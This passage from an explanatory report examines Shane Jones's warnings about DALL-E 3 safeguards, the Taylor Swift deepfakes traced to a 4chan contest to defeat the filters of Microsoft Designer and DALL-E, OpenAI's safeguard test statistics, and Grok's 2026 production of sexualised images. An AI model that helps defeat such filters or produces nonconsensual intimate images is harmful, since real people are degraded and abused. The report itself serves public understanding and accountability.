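| 30 January 2024 | Letter to members of Congress | Yes |
| 30 January 2024 | Letter to the state attorney general | Probably |
| 14 February 2024 | Internal post to Microsoft staff | Unclear |
| 6 March 2024 | Letter to Microsoft's board | Probably |
| 6 March 2024 | Letter to the FTC | Yes |

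The strangest gap in the bill is that it leaves out Jones's report to OpenAI, which Microsoft told him to make. OpenAI was neither a government body nor his employer, so it isn't among the recipients the bill lists. AI companies often build products on one another's models, so an employee who finds a flaw will often need to tell the company that made the model. Congress could close this gap by protecting reports to a developer whose model the employer uses.

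The exclusion of public posts looks deliberate. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) expected the bill not to protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups. They considered its limits sensible because companies have a legitimate interest in keeping trade secrets. LawAI adds that publishing information about dangerous capabilities could help others reproduce them. Neither concern applies to Jones's letter, which omitted the technique. But a law that protected careful public warnings would need a test to distinguish them from careless ones, and employees would have to guess how a court would apply it.

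Even a law that covered the LinkedIn post might not have kept it online. The bill prohibits employers from dismissing, demoting, threatening, harassing or otherwise discriminating against a whistleblower. Jones reported that he was ordered to delete the letter, but not that he was punished for writing it. If he had refused and lost his job, he could have won reinstatement, double back pay and compensation under the bill. He would first have had to complain to the Labor Department. If it took more than 180 days to decide, he could have gone to court.

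Congress had not passed the bill by August 2026. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a tracking page updated in June, still listed it as being in the Senate committee that received it in May 2025. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the best chance of a vote.

A separate bill, the FTC Whistleblower Act, would cover complaints like the one Jones sent to the FTC. Jan Schakowsky and two other members of Congress introduced it on 9 October 2026 to protect current and former employees who report violations of consumer protection or antitrust law to the agency. The FTC has no comprehensive programme to protect and reward whistleblowers, according to *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026), from Schakowsky's office.

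### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

On the same day, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reported that the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

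The researchers disagree. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit the company had brought in to investigate a security incident involving its AI agents. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni said the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, and their joint letter said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers allegedly mishandled, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

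The researchers published their letter after the dismissals, whereas Jones's dispute with Microsoft began with a public post. But Korbak's account resembles Jones's report to OpenAI in that both employers had approved contact with the outside organisation. The federal bill would not clearly protect what Korbak told METR either, since METR is not a government body or part of OpenAI.

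## Do the Taylor Swift deepfakes bear the warning out?

The Swift images support part of Jones's warning. People probably got forbidden pictures out of a product running on DALL-E 3, and the pictures did serious harm. But there is no public evidence that anyone used Jones's method to make them, and the December letter mentioned neither sexual images nor real people.

### How the images spread

Sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift went viral on X, formerly Twitter, on 24 January 2024. NBC News' *AI-generated nude images of Taylor Swift went viral on X* reported 27 million views and more than 260,000 likes in 19 hours. The Verge, quoted in Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning*, put one post at more than 45 million views in about 17 hours, and Taipei Times (2024) reported 47 million for a single image. The counts may differ because the outlets checked at different times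 or looked at different posts, and they can include several views by the same person.

Reality Defender, a company that detects deepfakes, found at least a couple of dozen different images. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *X has paused some Taylor Swift searches* (2024) reports that the most widely shared had a football theme and showed Swift painted or bloodied, and that some depicted violence against her.

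X suspended the account behind the viral post and later blocked searches for Swift's name. The South China Morning Post's *X lifts ban on Taylor Swift searches* reported that users who searched for it on Sunday 28 January got an error message, and that X lifted the block the next day. Ben Decker, founder of the threat intelligence firm Memetica, said the block was the simplest option for a platform that couldn't be sure it had found every copy.

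### Where did they come from?

404 Media reported on 25 January that the images had reached X from a Telegram group devoted to abusive images of women, where its reporters had seen them a day before they went viral. The reporters wrote that the group's tools included a free Microsoft image generator. Its follow-up, *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift*, identified the tool as Microsoft Designer and also traced the images to 4chan, an anonymous message board.

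Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, traced the Swift deepfakes to a contest on 4chan. Users competed to make lewd and sometimes violent images of famous women, according to The New York Times' *Fake and Explicit Images of Taylor Swift Started on 4chan, Study Says* (2024). One thread encouraged them to find ways around the safeguards of DALL-E, Designer and Bing Image Creator. The first explicit AI image of Swift appeared in the thread on 6 January, 11 days before the images reached Telegram and 12 before they reached X. Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* adds that the contests ran daily for weeks, and that Swift wasn't the most frequent target.

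Decker also dated one of the viral images to 6 January and said the wider campaign had begun in 2023. NBC News noticed a watermark from a website that had published fake nude pictures of celebrities for years. The watermark is compatible with Graphika's account, because the website could have copied the images from 4chan.

### Did Designer make them?

Designer probably made at least some of the deepfakes, but the evidence is circumstantial. It shows that these groups used Designer but doesn't connect any viral image to a particular request. Platformer wrote that Designer had created the images, which goes further than the 404 Media report it quoted. Reality Defender was 90 per cent confident that a diffusion model had made them. DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion are all diffusion models, and the company didn't try to work out which one had been used, according to CBS News' *Taylor Swift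 deepfakes spread online, sparking outrage*.

Microsoft told GeekWire that the origin of the images was unclear, but that it had strengthened its safeguards "out of extreme caution". Thurrott's *Microsoft Designer Adds New Safeguards to Block AI-Generated Porn Deepfakes* reports that Microsoft had been unable to reproduce the images with its tools and had so far found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its filters for explicit content. Microsoft tightened its checks on text prompts anyway. The following week, 404 Media confirmed that the workarounds people had reportedly used in Designer no longer worked.

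If the workarounds stopped working after Microsoft's changes, Designer had probably been vulnerable to them before. That makes Designer a plausible source of the viral images, though Microsoft could have fixed a weakness unrelated to them. Microsoft's failure to reproduce the images is weak evidence against Designer being the source, because the company didn't say whether its staff had tried before or after the filters changed.

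OpenAI's denial doesn't rule out that the images were made with Microsoft's Designer. According to The New York Times, OpenAI said the images were not made with its tools. CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge* reports a more specific denial, which covers ChatGPT and OpenAI's API but not Microsoft's products. Microsoft was better placed to settle the matter. It told 404 Media that its safeguards included operational monitoring and abuse detection, so it may have had records of the relevant requests. It was still investigating in early February 2024, and there is no sign that it published a result.

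### Was it the weakness Jones had reported?

In the 30 January letter reprinted in *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, Jones called the images "an example of the type of abuse I was concerned about". He also wrote that Microsoft "was aware of these vulnerabilities and the potential for abuse".

The Swift images probably involved the same kind of failure that Jones reported, in which people get forbidden pictures past a DALL-E 3 product's safeguards. But to argue that the companies could have prevented this incident by acting on his report, Jones needs to show that the same flaw was involved, so that repairing what he reported on 1 December would have stopped the images.

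Public evidence doesn't show that the deepfakes bear out Jones's warning, because outsiders can't compare his unpublished technique with what the 4chan users did. He wrote that the group was known to share simple techniques, but he didn't claim that his was one of them.

4chan users also knew how to misuse Bing Image Creator before Jones published his letter. In October 2023, Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* described them making antisemitic propaganda with it.

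If Microsoft was right that Jones's method failed in its tools, nobody could have used it to make the Swift images in Designer. But Microsoft said it had found no evidence of a bypass in the Swift case, even as it closed workarounds that people had reportedly used. This makes its denial about Jones's method somewhat less reassuring.

Jones's claim about what Microsoft knew is fair if he meant the general risk. He had told the company about one way to bypass the safeguards, and Bellingcat had publicly documented abuse of Microsoft's image tool. But Jones offered no evidence that the company knew about the particular workarounds used in January.

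### Did the letter foresee this harm?

The Swift deepfakes don't specifically bear out the warning in Jones's letter. Some of the images were violent, like those he had warned about, but the main harm was that strangers had made sexual images of a real woman without her consent and spread them to a huge audience. The letter doesn't show that Jones was worried about this in December, though he may well have been, and his unpublished reports to the companies might show it.

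Others had made the prediction much more clearly. Renee DiResta, research manager at the Stanford Internet Observatory, said after the images spread that specialists had warned for years that harassment and revenge porn would be the most significant abuse of this technology. The firm DeepTrace Labs had already reported in 2019 that the targets of explicit deepfakes were overwhelmingly women.

Still, the Swift case helps fill a gap in Jones's argument by showing how a bypass can hurt people other than its user. People on 4chan made the images to impress one another, and others then posted them on Telegram and X. A few people who can bypass a filter may therefore be enough to harm someone who has never used the tool.

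### How well did the safeguards protect public figures?

OpenAI knew before launch that DALL-E 3 could depict real people. In an early trial, about 3,500 images (just under 2.6 per cent) contained public figures. The company responded with refusals, a longer blocklist and an output classifier for public figures. It also had ChatGPT remove their names when rewriting requests.

OpenAI then had GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT, write 500 requests for public figures to test these measures. An early version of DALL-E 3 had produced public figures in 2.5 per cent of the images, and the launch version produced none. This doesn't prove that the true rate was zero. If each request produced one image and the results were independent, a model with a failure rate of about 0.6 per cent would still produce no public figures in 500 attempts about one time in twenty. The test also used direct requests, whereas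 the 4chan users were trying to evade the safeguards.

OpenAI ran another test with 500 requests from early users, chosen because they were likely to produce public figures. The results were as follows, with the third figure obtained by subtraction:

| Result | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT refused | 33.8% |
| The image component refused | 29.0% |
| Picture without a public figure | 36.5% |
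| Picture with a public figure | 0.7% |

ChatGPT made slightly more than half of the refusals, but the later checks might have caught many of the same requests. ChatGPT let through 66.2 per cent of requests, and about 1.1 per cent of those produced a public figure. If the later checks had worked equally well on the requests ChatGPT refused, the overall failure rate without its refusals would have been about 1.1 per cent instead of 0.7.

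But ChatGPT also removed names from the requests it let through, and OpenAI didn't measure how many failures this prevented.

Designer users didn't go through ChatGPT, so they probably lacked a substantial part of the protection in OpenAI's tests, unless Microsoft had built its own equivalent. Neither company published comparable results for Designer, so this is an inference. Microsoft could presumably have built an equivalent, since OpenAI told GeekWire that it declined requests for named public figures in its API as well as in ChatGPT.

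OpenAI didn't report a separate test of sexual images of public figures. But if the Swift images came from Designer, they are mainly evidence against Microsoft's safeguards and a weaker reason to withdraw DALL-E 3 from ChatGPT.

### Would suspending DALL-E 3 have prevented it?

A suspension on 14 December would have come in time, more than three weeks before the first Swift image appeared on 4chan. But it would have had to include Microsoft's Designer, and the letter didn't ask for that. OpenAI might have granted the request while Microsoft kept Designer running.

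If both companies had withdrawn the model, anyone who made a Swift image with Designer would have needed another generator. Designer was free and easy to use, so some people might not have bothered to find a replacement. Platformer expected free open-source tools to produce even more realistic images soon, which suggests that Designer still had some advantage in January 2024.

The contest would probably have continued, however. Cristina López G., a senior analyst at Graphika, said participants saw new restrictions as "just another obstacle to 'defeat'". Bloomberg reported that people on 4chan were still asking for deepfakes of Swift on 30 January, after Microsoft had strengthened Designer's safeguards. So a suspension would probably have prevented some of these images and reduced the number of people able to make them, without ending the abuse.

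There were also less drastic options. Microsoft tightened Designer's filters within days while keeping it available, and it could have tried to find and close such workarounds in December. X could have removed the viral post much sooner, which would have limited the damage regardless of which tool made the images.

Other tools have since caused the same problem. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps from Apple's and Google's stores and found that 109 could make fake nudes of real people, according to the news outlet Indicator. Another 16 refused only some of the attempts.

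### The law since 2025

When the Swift images spread, no federal law prohibited sexual deepfakes. In 2025, Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which made it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person, including deepfakes, without their consent. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images, and any copies, within 48 hours of a request, according to Hays Post's *Was your intimate image shared online without your consent?* (2026). The FTC, which Jones wrote to in March 2024, takes reports about platforms that miss the deadline, according to its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026).

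The 48-hour limit wouldn't have helped much with the most viewed Swift post, which X took down after about 17 hours. It would have been more useful against the copies that stayed up. The Act also deals with publishing images, whereas Jones was worried about the systems that make them.

Minnesota has tried to regulate the tools themselves by banning "nudification" technology. By the end of July 2026, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, had sued to block the law. Masnick (2026) strongly criticised both Grok and nudification apps but considered the ban far too broad and clearly unconstitutional.

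### Grok and Copilot in 2026

Grok had caused a much larger scandal that January, when users had it edit photographs to undress women and children. The New York Times (2026) reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate examined a random sample of 20,000 Grok images from 29 December to 8 January and judged about 65 per cent of them sexualised, including 101 images of children. Extrapolating from the sample, the group estimated that Grok had produced more than three million sexualised images, over 23,000 of them of children.

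This was a different kind of failure from the one Jones reported, because many of Grok's users got what they asked for without having to defeat a filter.

Later that month, 35 attorneys general, including Nick Brown of Washington State, wrote to xAI. Jones had written to Brown's office two years earlier, when Bob Ferguson ran it. According to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General, the group asked how xAI would make sure that Grok was "no longer capable" of producing nonconsensual intimate images. It also asked how the company would remove existing images, act against the users responsible and let people on X control whether Grok could edit their content.

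The demand about Grok's capabilities resembles Jones's call for a safer model, but xAI could try to satisfy it with better filters alone.

Microsoft's users still ask for sexual images too. *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts* (Cox, 2026) described internal documents about contractors who review requests and uploaded pictures from Copilot, the company's chatbot. Users had asked it to shorten a real woman's skirt and to put people in sexual positions. One reviewer said that many of the requests were sexual and "dubiously consensual". The contractors' job was to judge how well the edited pictures matched the requests, not to flag abuse.
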